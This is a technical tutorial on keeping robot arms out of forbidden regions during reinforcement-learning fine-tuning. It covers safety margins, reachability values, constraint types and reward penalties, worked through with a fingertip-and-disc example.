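# Keeping a robot out of forbidden regions while fine-tuning its policy with reinforcement learning

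## Fine-tuning a trained robot policy, and how it can enter places it must not

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning takes a robot controller, called a policy, that can already do its job to some degree and trains it further. Roboticists usually create the first version, the base policy, by training a neural network to copy human demonstrations, but it tends to be slower and less reliable than they want. During fine-tuning, the robot attempts the task repeatedly, a program or a person scores each attempt, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy toward behavior that scored well.

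Fine-tuning can greatly increase a policy's success rate. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) froze a base policy that never succeeded in hanging a snack packet on a rack, then trained a small network on top to correct it. Success on that task rose from 0% to 85%. Average success over four tasks, one of them simulated, rose from 38.8% to 91.2%.

Those percentages measure how often the arm finished the task and do not measure the route it took. Many workplaces contain a forbidden region, a volume that the arm must stay out of, such as the space over an open container or where a worker puts their hands. Training a policy on task success alone does not penalize it for entering that region.

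### States, actions, reward, and a disc to stay out of

In RL, a state describes the robot's situation at one instant, including the joint angles, the position of the gripper, and the positions of nearby objects. A real robot has to rely on camera images and joint readings alone. An action is the command for the next instant, for example a small displacement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action or, more often, into a probability for each possible action. After every action the robot receives a reward, a number the designer has tied to progress or success. One attempt at the task is an episode, the record of it is a rollout, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many systems also discount rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*, with γ slightly below 1. RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

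In a simple example, a fingertip moves in a plane at 0.25 m/s. A control step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the fingertip covers 0.0125 m per step. It starts at (−0.4, 0), in metres, and its goal is (0.4, 0). The forbidden region is a disc of radius 0.1 m around the origin. The reward is −1 per step, with no discount, and the episode ends when the fingertip reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

The straight line is 0.8 m long and takes 64 steps, 16 of them inside the disc, for a return of −64. The shortest permitted route follows a tangent to the disc, a short arc of the rim and a second tangent, for a total of 0.387 + 0.051 + 0.387 = 0.825 m. It takes about 66 steps, for a return of about −66. An attempt that never arrives returns −100. Because the reward does not depend on the disc, the route through it scores about two points higher than the route around it, for arriving about a tenth of a second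 sooner.

Both routes count equally toward the task success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task. Only the longer route counts toward the safe success rate, because that rate also requires the robot to stay out of the forbidden region for the whole episode.

### What the base policy is

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which records pairs of state and human action and trains the network to reproduce the action from the state. This can fail near obstacles. If half the demonstrators steer the fingertip to the left of the disc and half to the right, a network that outputs one best-fit action per state learns the average of the two, which takes the fingertip straight into the disc.

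Diffusion policies avoid the averaging. The network starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until an action remains, so one draw can produce a left-hand route and the next a right-hand one. The process often takes up to 100 denoising steps. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) found that RL could fine-tune only the last few. Flow-matching policies also start from noise, but their network learns a velocity that carries the noise toward an action.

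A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes a language model that only selects from a set of ready-made skills. Some VLAs output actions as discrete symbols, as a language model outputs words, and others end in a diffusion or flow-matching component.

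Many of these policies produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot executes some or all of it before the policy computes the next chunk. On a phone-charging task, Zhao and colleagues used chunks of ten actions at 30 actions per second, so the policy computed a new chunk three times a second. The fingertip covers 0.125 m in ten steps, which is more than the radius of the disc. A safety check that ran only between chunks could therefore miss a violation where the path clips the disc's edge.

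### How PPO and GRPO change a policy

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) works in rounds. In each round, the current policy produces a batch of rollouts. For each action in them, the algorithm computes an advantage, A, which is the return from that step onward minus the return that a second network, the value function, predicted for that state. A positive advantage means that the action turned out better than usual there. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights to make actions with positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable, but it limits the size of the change. It maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, clip keeps ρ between the two bounds, and ε is a small number, commonly 0.2. With ε = 0.2, once an action with positive advantage is 1.2 times as probable as before, making it more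 probable does not increase this objective any further in that round. No simple formula gives the probability of a diffusion policy's final action, so Ren and colleagues treat every denoising step as a small action of its own, whose probability can be calculated.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training language models, drops the value function. It runs a group of rollouts from the same starting state, which is easy in a simulator but awkward on a real table. A rollout's advantage is its return minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every action in the rollout gets that same advantage. The update then uses a clipped ratio like PPO's. Suppose two fingertip rollouts cross the disc and return −64, while two go around it and return −66. The average is −65 and the standard deviation is 1, so the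 rollouts that crossed get +1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if the detour took twenty extra steps instead of two. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny gain from crossing the disc can push the policy toward crossing as strongly as a large gain would.

The clip in both algorithms limits how much the probabilities of actions change in one round, but it does not limit where the robot goes. Small changes in these probabilities also add up over hundreds of rounds.

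### Three ways into the region

Exploration is the most direct cause. A policy can only discover better actions if it sometimes tries actions it would not otherwise choose, so training adds randomness. Ren and colleagues found that raising the minimum noise in their diffusion policy's sampling helped it explore. Suppose the base policy steers the fingertip around the disc with 1 cm to spare, and exploration adds an independent sideways error with a standard deviation of 2 mm at each step. If nothing corrects the drift, its standard deviation after 25 steps is 2 × √25 = 10 mm. The fingertip draws level with the disc at about that point, and roughly one rollout in six would by then have drifted more than 1 cm toward it. A policy that reacts to its own errors would do better, but exploration would still add noise at every step.

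The task reward is a more persistent cause, since its effect grows as training succeeds. Any reward for speed encourages shortcuts, and discounting rewards speed even when the designer didn't intend it to. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained real arms with HIL-SERL, using a reward for finishing the task and no separate reward for speed. Their discount for plugging a memory card into a motherboard was 0.97 per step, so a success after 66 steps was worth 6% less than one after 64. Across their tasks, the trained policies averaged 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation. (HIL-SERL trains a new policy with the help of demonstrations, so it is closely related to fine-tuning but not an example of it.) Most users want this speed, but the same pressure to finish sooner drives the fingertip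 through the disc. In a simulator, the shortcut may also exploit an error in the modelled contact physics, in which case it fails in some new way on the real arm.

The third cause is that the base policy may already pass through the region before any fine-tuning, because someone declared the region forbidden after the demonstrations were over. For example, a technician may bolt a camera to the table, or a new rule may keep arms away from a walkway. Demonstrators who had no reason to avoid the origin would have drawn straight lines through it, and a policy that imitates them well would do the same. RL fine-tuning then inherits the violation, and the usual precaution of keeping the new policy close to the old one, so that it does not forget its skills, helps to preserve that violation. If the boundary exists only in a software file, the camera images don't show it.

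### Violations during training and after it

A violation on a real arm does damage during training, even if the final policy turns out well. Luo and colleagues trained for 32,000 control steps on the memory-card task. If the robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering a forbidden region at each step, it would enter about 32 times in that run. In a simulator those entries would harm nobody, and a designer may reasonably accept thousands of them if the finished policy makes none.

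The finished policy also runs under different conditions from those in training. Zhao and colleagues add exploration noise and human corrections while the policy learns, then switch both off. Removing the noise should make violations rarer, but removing the human can make them more common. The intervention rate on their cloth-aligning task was 65.3%, and a policy that avoided violations because a person kept taking over has not yet shown that it can avoid them alone. The violation counts during and after training can move in opposite directions, so a result that gives only one leaves the other unknown.

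### Ordinary practice on real arms

People who run RL on real hardware have long had to guard against erratic policies, and they do so mostly with ordinary engineering around the learner. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the software on which HIL-SERL builds, requires a low-level controller safe enough for the algorithm to explore with random actions. In HIL-SERL's contact tasks, that controller acts like a spring and damper between the gripper and the position the policy requests. The arm pushes harder when the requested position is further away, so the system limits the force by capping that distance. This protects the parts from hard shoves, but it doesn't stop the arm from entering a forbidden region gently.

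A bounding box limits the arm's position. In HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough*, the user enters a lower and an upper limit for the arm's pose before training and checks that the resulting box suits safe exploration. The box keeps the arm away from the far wall or the edge of the table, but it cannot keep the fingertip out of the disc. Any box or other convex shape that contains both the start and the goal also contains the straight line between them, which runs through the disc's centre.

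In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot and can take over with a 3D mouse at any step, intervening often at first and less as the policy improves. Hugging Face's *HIL-SERL Real Robot Training Workflow Guide* lists correcting unsafe behaviour as one of the operator's jobs. But the advice in HIL-SERL's own walkthrough is mostly about learning speed. It suggests letting the robot move randomly for 20 to 30 steps early in training, then guiding the part toward its slot. At ten steps per second, that wait lasts two to three seconds, while the fingertip crosses the whole disc in 0.8 seconds.

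Ending the episode is the other common tool. HIL-SERL caps episodes at 20 to 200 steps, after which a script or a person puts everything back. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) goes further because its robots work unattended. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, develop the policies on eight two-armed stations. Each robot has hard limits on its configuration and motion, and breaching one immediately fails the task and triggers an automatic reset. The grippers also have a torque limit, so that a bad contact stalls them instead of breaking hardware.

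Ending the episode when the robot enters a forbidden region works if reward comes only from success, as in the pin-insertion task of Xiao and colleagues, because the robot then forfeits the reward. With the fingertip's reward of −1 per step, the same rule would teach the policy to run into the disc as fast as it could. The straight path reaches the rim after 24 steps, so an episode that ends there returns −24, which is better than the −66 for going around the disc or the −64 for cutting through it.

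Some industrial arms have controllers that can enforce a keep-out zone whatever the policy commands. Such a controller acts as a simple shield, a component outside the policy that intervenes on unsafe actions. Doosan Robotics' *Space Limit Setting* offers spheres, cylinders, cuboids and polyhedra, and the user chooses whether the valid space is inside or outside the shape. To keep the robot out of the disc, the user can define a cylinder standing on the table and choose the outside. The user must also decide whether the limit applies to the whole robot or only to the tool's centre point. If it applies only to the centre point, the arm's elbow can swing through the cylinder while the tool stays well clear of it.

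## What counts as a forbidden region

A forbidden region is strictly a set of states rather than a volume, although a user can mark one in an arm controller by choosing a shape from a menu. Training software needs the region as a function it can evaluate at every control step. Roboticists usually use a safety margin g(s), which is positive when the state s is outside the region, negative when it is inside and zero on the boundary.

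For the disc, the margin is the fingertip's distance from the centre minus the radius, g = √(x² + y²) − 0.1. It is 0.3 m at the start, (−0.4, 0), and −0.1 m at the origin. Many training methods need only the margin's sign, which they turn into a cost, a signal separate from the reward that is 1 on each step inside the region and 0 otherwise. The margin is more informative because it shrinks as the fingertip approaches the disc, while the cost stays at 0 until the fingertip is inside.

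Other shapes need only slightly more work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) builds constraints from boxes, which limit each coordinate to an interval, and convex hulls, which are defined by a list of linear inequalities. The designer can require the robot to stay inside or outside such a shape. For a forbidden 0.2 m square centered on the origin, a suitable margin is max(|x|, |y|) − 0.1. At (0.15, 0.15) this gives 5 cm, although the nearest corner is 7.1 cm away. The formula has the right sign everywhere but understates the distance near corners, which is a harmless error. For a convex hull, the margin is the largest of the point's signed distances beyond the faces, because a point beyond any one face is outside the hull.

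When several constraints apply at once, the overall margin is the smallest of the individual ones. An L-shaped fixture, for example, is two boxes and the smaller of their two margins. A single convex hull around it would also forbid the notch, where the robot may need to work. (Many papers use the opposite sign, with positive numbers for violations, so anyone who copies a formula from them has to swap minimum and maximum.)

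### From a volume in the workspace to a set of joint angles

The disc lies in the workspace, the physical space around the robot, but the motors turn joints. Forward kinematics is the calculation that converts joint angles into positions. Suppose the arm has its base at (0, −0.5) and two links of 0.4 m each, with the first link at an angle q₁ to the x-axis and the elbow bent by q₂. The fingertip is then at

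x = 0.4 cos q₁ + 0.4 cos(q₁ + q₂)

y = −0.5 + 0.4 sin q₁ + 0.4 sin(q₁ + q₂)

Substituting these into the disc's margin gives a margin for each pair of joint angles, and the forbidden region in joint space is every pair for which the margin is negative. The single disc becomes two separate patches of joint angles, because the arm can put its fingertip on the disc's centre with the elbow bent by 103° to either side. Tracing the outlines of such patches is easy for two joints but impractical for seven, so software checks one configuration at a time, which takes only the forward kinematics and a distance calculation.

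A margin computed only for the fingertip ignores the rest of the arm, as does a controller limit that applies only to the tool's centre point. With the fingertip at (0, 0.25), the fingertip's margin is 15 cm, but the forearm passes 8.7 cm from the disc's centre and so cuts through the disc. The same happens wherever the fingertip is directly behind the disc as seen from the base. The routes around the two sides of the disc are equally long for the fingertip, but this arm can only take the one on the near side. Collision checkers handle this by wrapping each link in simple shapes such as spheres or capsules and taking the smallest margin over all of them.

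A held tool extends the arm, and it changes from task to task. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the tool its own constraint, separate from the arm's. During training, a box of varying size was attached to the end of the arm, and a violation was recorded if any of its eight corners came within 2.5 cm of an obstacle. Checking only the corners is fast but can miss contact. A thin vertical post could touch the middle of a box 20 cm wide while every corner was still 10 cm away. The system also has two modes, one in which the tool may touch its surroundings, as it must to pick something up, and one in which it may not. The same pose can therefore be allowed during a grasp and forbidden on the way to it, so the state has to include the mode as well as the joint angles.

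### Safe now and already lost

So far we have assumed that the fingertip can stop or turn instantly. A real arm has inertia, so the state must also include velocity. If the arm can accelerate or brake at no more than 0.5 m/s², a fingertip moving at 0.25 m/s needs 0.25² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.0625 m = 6.25 cm to stop.

Suppose the fingertip is 3 cm from the disc at that speed and heading for the centre. Its margin is positive, so its state belongs to the safe set, which contains all states currently outside the forbidden region. Under full braking it still reaches the rim after 0.14 seconds, at 0.18 m/s, and stops 3.25 cm inside. Swerving does not help either. At constant velocity, the fingertip would be 8 cm from the disc's centre after 0.2 seconds. An acceleration of 0.5 m/s² in any direction can shift that position by at most 1 cm, so every place the fingertip can reach by then is inside the disc.

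The feasible set excludes such states because it contains only those from which some policy can stay out of the forbidden region forever. A fingertip moving straight toward the region at 0.25 m/s must be at least 6.25 cm away for its state to be in the set, and at 0.5 m/s it must be at least 25 cm away. A delay of one control step before the brakes respond adds 1.25 cm to the required distance, and a ten-step action chunk adds 12.5 cm.

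An arm can stay out of a fixed region for ever by standing still outside it. To check that a state is feasible, it is therefore enough to show that the arm can brake to a halt from there without entering the region. Control theorists call a set of states invariant if some control can keep the system inside it indefinitely, and the states in which the arm is at rest outside the region form such a set. The argument does not hold if the region can move, as a worker's hands do.

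Feasibility also depends on the policy. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) studies a simulated vehicle that approaches an obstacle and can brake but not steer. The paper finds the boundary of the largest feasible set by simulating full braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds. It also defines a feasible set for each policy, made up of the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. This set always lies within the largest one, and it is small for a policy that brakes late. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference on a similar braking task. After 50 training steps, the policy still drove into states where a violation was inevitable. After 10,000, its plotted path stayed clear of them. Fine-tuning can shrink a policy's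 feasible set as well as enlarge it. For example, an update that makes a base policy faster can cause it to violate the constraint from a starting position that was previously safe, even though the forbidden region is unchanged.

Authors use these terms differently, which causes confusion. For Hao and colleagues, the fingertip 3 cm from the disc is in the safe set. In the lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fisac (2022) calls the forbidden region the "failure set" and uses "unsafe set" for the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. By that definition, the same fingertip is already unsafe.

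### The best worst-case margin

To tell the two kinds of state apart, a robot needs a number that accounts for the future. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, supplies one. For each state it asks how small the margin will get at the worst moment from now on, if the robot acts as well as it can to keep it large:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all times t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) ]

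This is the safety value. A state is feasible exactly when V(s) is zero or more. The fingertip 3 cm from the disc has g = +3 cm and V = −3.25 cm, since even the best response ends up 3.25 cm inside. At 10 cm and the same speed, V is +3.75 cm. Many versions also include an opponent. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, for instance,

 which appeared in 2026, takes the worst case over disturbances as well as over time. If a heavy payload could cut the available deceleration to 0.4 m/s², the robust calculation would use the longer stopping distance of 7.8 cm.

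This value differs from an ordinary return because it takes the minimum of the margins along a route, not their sum. Suppose one route has margins of 30, 5, −1, 5 and 30 cm at five successive steps, and another has 5 cm at all five. If the margin were a reward, the first route would have the higher return, 69 against 25. But its minimum is −1, against 5 for the second route, so it ranks lower. Clearance at the other steps can't make up for the one step inside the region.

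RL algorithms learn a value by backing it up, which means updating the estimate for a state from the estimate for the state that follows. For an ordinary reward r, the backup is V(s) = max over actions of [ r + γV(s′) ], where s′ is the next state. The corresponding rule for safety is

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin after the next step. This rule is correct but a poor basis for learning, because wrong answers can also satisfy it. If an arm is at rest with a margin of 0.3 m, and the initial guess for the worst margin is −5 in every state, the rule gives min{0.3, −5} = −5, so the guess never improves.

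Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. The first term covers the case where the episode ends now, which has probability 1 − γ, so only the present margin counts. The second term covers the case where the episode continues, and it uses the minimum as before. The arm at rest now has only one consistent value, 0.3 m. Repeated updates approach this value from any starting guess because each update is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the error by at most γ.

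Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe. At 0.25 m/s and 6 cm from the disc, the braking fingertip can no longer avoid the disc, though it misses stopping in time only barely, with a true value of −0.25 cm. Working the discounted rule backwards along the braking path with γ = 0.9 gives +1.7 cm, so a robot that relied on this value would carry on. With γ = 0.99 the result is −0.01 cm, which barely has the right sign. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) notes that some discounted formulations obtain their contraction by changing what the value means, and proposes an operator that keeps the zero boundary in place. The more common remedy is to raise γ toward 1 during training.

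Slow learning is a separate problem. A one-step backup propagates information about a violation back by one step per update, and the fingertip at 6 cm is already bound to end up inside the disc ten steps before it comes to rest there. Chen and colleagues instead update each state using the worst margin over a longer stretch of random length, averaging 100 steps at their main setting. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this located the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states more accurately than the one-step method.

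Hamilton-Jacobi solvers can compute the value for small systems, but a robot arm has too many state variables for the grid they use, so the value is learned instead. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, seven angles and seven velocities, and 50 grid points per variable would make about 6 × 10²³ points. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact solutions on small problems, then learned safe behaviour for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. At that size there is no grid solution to compare with, so the learned value is an estimate that may be too high or too low. The same caution applies to a control barrier function, which limits how fast a function of the state may fall, if a network has learned that function from data.

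### Three strengths of requirement

Even with the region settled, "stay out" can mean several things. The weakest common version limits average cost: the number of steps inside the region, averaged over episodes, must not exceed some limit. A stronger kind of requirement limits the probability that an episode contains any entry at all. The strictest demands g(s) ≥ 0 at every step of every episode. Here is how three fingertip policies fare if the limits are 1 step on average and a 5% chance of entry:

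| Policy | Average cost | Episodes with an entry | Average cost at most 1 | Chance of entry at most 5% | No entry at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips the rim for 1 step in every episode | 1 | 100% | Meets | Fails | Fails |
| Crosses the disc, for 16 steps, in 1 episode out of 100 | 0.16 | 1% | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Always goes around | 0 | 0% | Meets | Meets | Meets |

A policy can meet a limit on the chance of entry and still exceed a limit on average cost, because the first limit doesn't cap the time spent inside. For example, a policy that gets stuck in the disc for 50 steps in 4 episodes out of 100 passes the 5% test, but its average cost of 2 per episode is over the limit.

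A designer can, however, choose the cost so that limiting its average also limits the probability of entry. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for episodes of T + 1 steps by assigning a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each step inside and −δ/(T + 1) to each step outside, where δ is the permitted chance of entry. Over an episode, these add up to the number of steps inside minus δ. If the average total is at most zero, the expected number of steps inside is at most δ, and so is the chance of any entry. (Discounting the cost loosens the guarantee slightly.) This cost can also rule out policies that meet the probability limit. The policy that crosses the disc once in 100 episodes easily meets a 5% limit on entries, but training under this cost would reject it because its average of 0.16 steps inside exceeds 0.05.

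Some constraints are stricter than a limit on average cost but looser than a total ban. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that requires the total cost to stay within a budget in every episode, with probability 1, rather than on average. With a budget of one step, the robot could still clip the rim for one step in every episode. Goodall requires the probability limit to hold from every permitted starting state. An average over starting states could meet the limit even if the robot nearly always failed from one of them.

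A constraint's name doesn't always match what it limits. The "episode probability constraint" in *Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) limits the discounted share of steps on which an event occurs, not the probability that it occurs during an episode. The policy that clips the rim spends about 1.5% of its steps inside the disc, so it could satisfy a 2% limit while entering in every episode. A low per-step rate can also mislead, since a 0.1% chance of entry at each step becomes a 6.4% chance over a 66-step route.

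If every limit is zero, these distinctions disappear, because an average of zero steps inside the region means that the robot enters it with probability zero. However, training toward a limit of zero does not guarantee that the policy meets it. No finite number of test episodes without an entry can prove that the robot will never enter. Proving that requires an argument about how the robot moves and what it knows about its surroundings.

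### How the robot knows where the region is

All of these definitions assume that someone can compute g(s). The most dependable way is to measure the region and enter its coordinates, as one would for a camera bolted to the table. The measurement and the arm's tracking will still have some error. If the errors add up to at most 1.5 cm, enlarging the disc's radius from 10 to 11.5 cm accounts for them and lengthens the shortest route by less than 1 cm. In a tight space, however, the same margin can block the route. A tool 6 cm wide fits through an 8 cm gap, but not through the 5 cm left after adding 1.5 cm to each side.

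For objects that move or change between runs, software can fit a simple shape to the points that a depth camera records. An ellipsoid is convenient because one smooth formula describes it. If c is its centre and the matrix M sets its size and orientation, a point p is inside when (p − c)ᵀM(p − c) is less than 1. The camera can't see the far side of an object, so the fit has no points there, and a fit that minimizes average error leaves some of the visible points outside. An ellipsoid that encloses all of them also encloses free space. The smallest ellipsoid around a box, for example, has 2.7 times the box's volume.

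Lee and colleagues divided the space into a grid of 5 cm cells and used a network to estimate which cells were occupied, including those the camera could not see. Their single camera stood at the side of the table, and the gripper blocked much of its view. The network carried over its earlier estimates for the hidden parts of the tabletop, which is sensible for a table but riskier for a hand, since the hand may have moved. Processing the camera's points took 7.9 milliseconds on average and 72 milliseconds at worst. The fingertip moves 1.8 cm in 72 milliseconds.

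Some rules have no obvious geometry. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of not pointing a knife at a human. In its method, experts write the rule in terms of simpler statements, such as whether the robot is holding the knife, and a network estimates from an image how true each statement is. When the system reports a violation, a person can see which statement caused it. The output is a score between 0 and 1 rather than a distance, so it does not directly show whether the robot has room to stop. ShieldVLA, a method for fine-tuning VLAs, also derives its margins from images.

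A general-purpose vision-language model might help recognize danger because it can compare an image with a text description. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) tested this in simulated driving, not on a robot arm. It used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, without further training. CLIP's scores supplemented the reward and the safety signal used to train a separate driving policy. In the hardest setting of the MetaDrive simulator, the rate of catastrophes, defined as episodes whose total cost exceeds four times the permitted average, fell from 31.6% to 19.4%.

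The evidence suggests that the model did not predict collisions in advance. Tetteh and Fleming tested this in a different simulated environment, a racing track, by comparing scores from the 1 to 40 steps before a contact with scores from other moments. None of the scores rose before contact, and on average they were lower. The part of the method that fed danger scores into the safety signal had almost no effect on training. In the hardest driving setting, 28.6% of the new policies' episodes combined zero cost with very little return, compared with 5.2% for the baseline, so some of the improvement may come from cars driving less. In the easiest setting, the catastrophe rate rose from 14.0% to 32.7%.

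A fall in violations is therefore weak evidence that an image-based estimate can locate a forbidden region. Chen and colleagues tested anticipation directly by dividing the warning time before each violation by the longest warning possible in that episode. A monitor that always raises the alarm would get a perfect score, so this measure should be paired with a count of false alarms. To leave the fingertip enough distance to stop when it is moving at 0.25 m/s, a warning must come at least 6.25 cm, or five control steps, before the rim.

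## Penalties for entering the region

Subtracting a penalty from the reward is the simplest way to make an RL algorithm take a forbidden region into account. If r is the task reward for a step, c is the cost and p is the penalty, the policy trains on

r′ = r − p·c

Crossing the disc now gives the fingertip a return of −64 − 16p, because 16 of the 64 steps are inside, while the detour still gives −66. The detour therefore has the higher return when p exceeds 2/16 = 0.125. Above this threshold, it also has a higher return than shallower cuts through the disc, which spend fewer steps inside but save less distance.

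### Too small a penalty permits crossing, too large a one causes freezing

A much larger penalty can teach the robot to stand still instead of attempting the task. Suppose an unskilled policy takes 66 steps per attempt and crosses the disc in 30% of attempts. It spends an average of 0.3 × 16 = 4.8 steps inside, so its expected return is −66 − 4.8p. Standing still until the episode times out returns −100, which is better than trying once p exceeds 34/4.8, or about 7.1. The detour would be better than either, but the policy cannot yet follow it reliably, and a policy that stands still collects no more data from which to learn it.

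The upper end of this window depends on how often the base policy already crosses the region. A policy that crosses every time does worse than standing still once the penalty p exceeds 2.25, while for one that crosses in 1% of attempts, the threshold is about 200.

The window also depends on the task reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with HIL-SERL's discount of 0.97 per step, the window runs from about 0.0014 to 0.07. A penalty of 0.125 is barely enough under the first reward but would freeze the same unskilled policy under this one.

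GRPO can narrow the window further, because it compares each rollout with the average of its group. If one rollout in a group of four crosses the disc, one goes around and two time out, their average return is −82.5 − 4p. If p is below about 1.5, the crossing is better than average, so the update makes it more likely, even though the detour scores higher. If p is above about 4.4, timing out is also better than average, so the update makes it more likely too.

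### When a finite penalty is enough

Penalties have good theoretical support. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that, under certain conditions, with any penalty above a finite threshold, every optimal policy for the penalized reward stays out of the region and earns the highest return that any safe policy can.

Their argument assumes that the robot starts in the feasible set, that rewards are bounded, and that motion is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that once the robot leaves the feasible set, it will reach the forbidden region within some fixed number of steps, T, whatever it does.

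From a state outside the feasible set, the robot can then collect only a limited amount of reward before it incurs the penalty. The discounted penalty is at least γ^T p, so raising p can make the state's value arbitrarily low. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the value of staying in the feasible set has a lower bound that does not depend on p. Above some finite p, leaving the feasible set is therefore worse than staying in it. The basic proof treats entry as final. If the robot can pass through the region and keep collecting reward, as the fingertip can, the threshold is higher but still finite.

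Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a simple bound for the required size. They replace the reward with −C on every step after entry, for ever, and show that an optimal policy stays safe if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest task rewards for a step, and H is the largest number of steps between a violation becoming unavoidable and actually happening. For rewards between −1 and 0, C must exceed 1/γᴴ. A fingertip moving at 0.25 m/s that starts braking just too late takes about ten steps to enter the disc, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is 1.1, equivalent to a single penalty of about 111 on entry. If a violation became unavoidable 100 steps in advance, C would have to exceed 2.7. With γ = 0.9, the two bounds are 2.9 and about 38,000, because a penalty 100 steps away is discounted almost to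 zero.

Massiani and colleagues found the same exponential growth in an example of a robot on a shelf. The robot earns −1 per unit of time on the shelf and +1 per unit of time while falling, until it hits the floor and breaks. With their settings, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and 39 if it lasts three.

The task reward can also raise the threshold. In a simulated satellite problem, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was 1 for reaching the target state. The threshold was 111 when they rewarded the satellite for being near the right position at any speed, and 136 when they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use.

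The theorem covers a total ban, not a permitted level of risk. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action and a rewarding one that leads to failure. The best policy within their risk limit takes the rewarding action 10% of the time. With a penalty instead of a limit, the best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so maximizing the reward does not single out the 10% policy.

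### What changes during fine-tuning

The theorem describes an exact optimum, but fine-tuning stops well short of one. A neural network also uses the same weights for all states, so an update that improves its behaviour far from the region can worsen it at its edge. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough for such policies. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* that cost shaping usually gives no strict safety guarantee. In their vehicle simulations, a learned filter on the actions satisfied constraints better than reward shaping did.

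The designer rarely knows the threshold either. Calculating it requires the return of the best safe policy and the longest delay before an unavoidable violation, and nobody has measured these for a new task on a real arm. A penalty set too low lets the robot enter the region, while one set too high may stop it from moving at all.

Exploration noise removes the premise of deterministic motion. Suppose that random drift has a standard deviation of 1 cm by the time the fingertip reaches the disc, and that each accidental entry lasts four steps. The policy can aim for a wider arc, which costs about half a step per extra centimetre of clearance. The best trade-off then depends on the penalty:

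| Penalty per step inside | Best clearance | Attempts that enter the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 cm | 14% |
| 5 | 2.4 cm | 0.9% |
| 50 | 3.2 cm | 0.08% |

No finite penalty brings the last column to zero. Switching off the noise after training would make all three routes safe, provided nothing else disturbs the arm.

Entries also become too rare to learn from. If 1% of rollouts enter the disc, about 60% of batches of 50 rollouts contain no entry. In those batches the penalized reward is the same as the original, and the update shifts the policy toward shorter routes, which run closer to the rim. The policy drifts inward until it enters the disc often enough for the penalty to push it back, and on a real arm each of those entries is a violation.

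Thomas and colleagues reduce the number of real violations by learning a model of the robot's motion. Their algorithm starts from states the robot has visited, predicts ten steps ahead, and trains the policy on both predicted and real violations. On four simulated walking and running tasks, it earned returns similar to or better than those of several safe RL methods without such a model, with a fraction of their violations. Raising the penalty C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

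### Penalties that begin before the boundary

A penalty can also begin outside the region and grow as the safety margin shrinks. For example, the designer might set the penalty to p inside the disc and reduce it steadily to zero at 5 cm outside the rim. The policy then learns from near misses, which are more common than entries and do no damage. The fingertip would need about 69 steps instead of 66 to avoid the penalty altogether.

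This becomes a problem when the robot has to work close to the region. Suppose a task takes 80 steps, 20 of them spent fitting a part 2 cm from the boundary. At that distance the penalty is 0.6p per step, so a successful attempt returns −80 − 12p. Once p exceeds about 1.7, standing still scores higher, even though no attempt has entered the region. The satellite's speed penalty had a related effect, because it lowered the value of safe behaviour and so failure needed a larger penalty.

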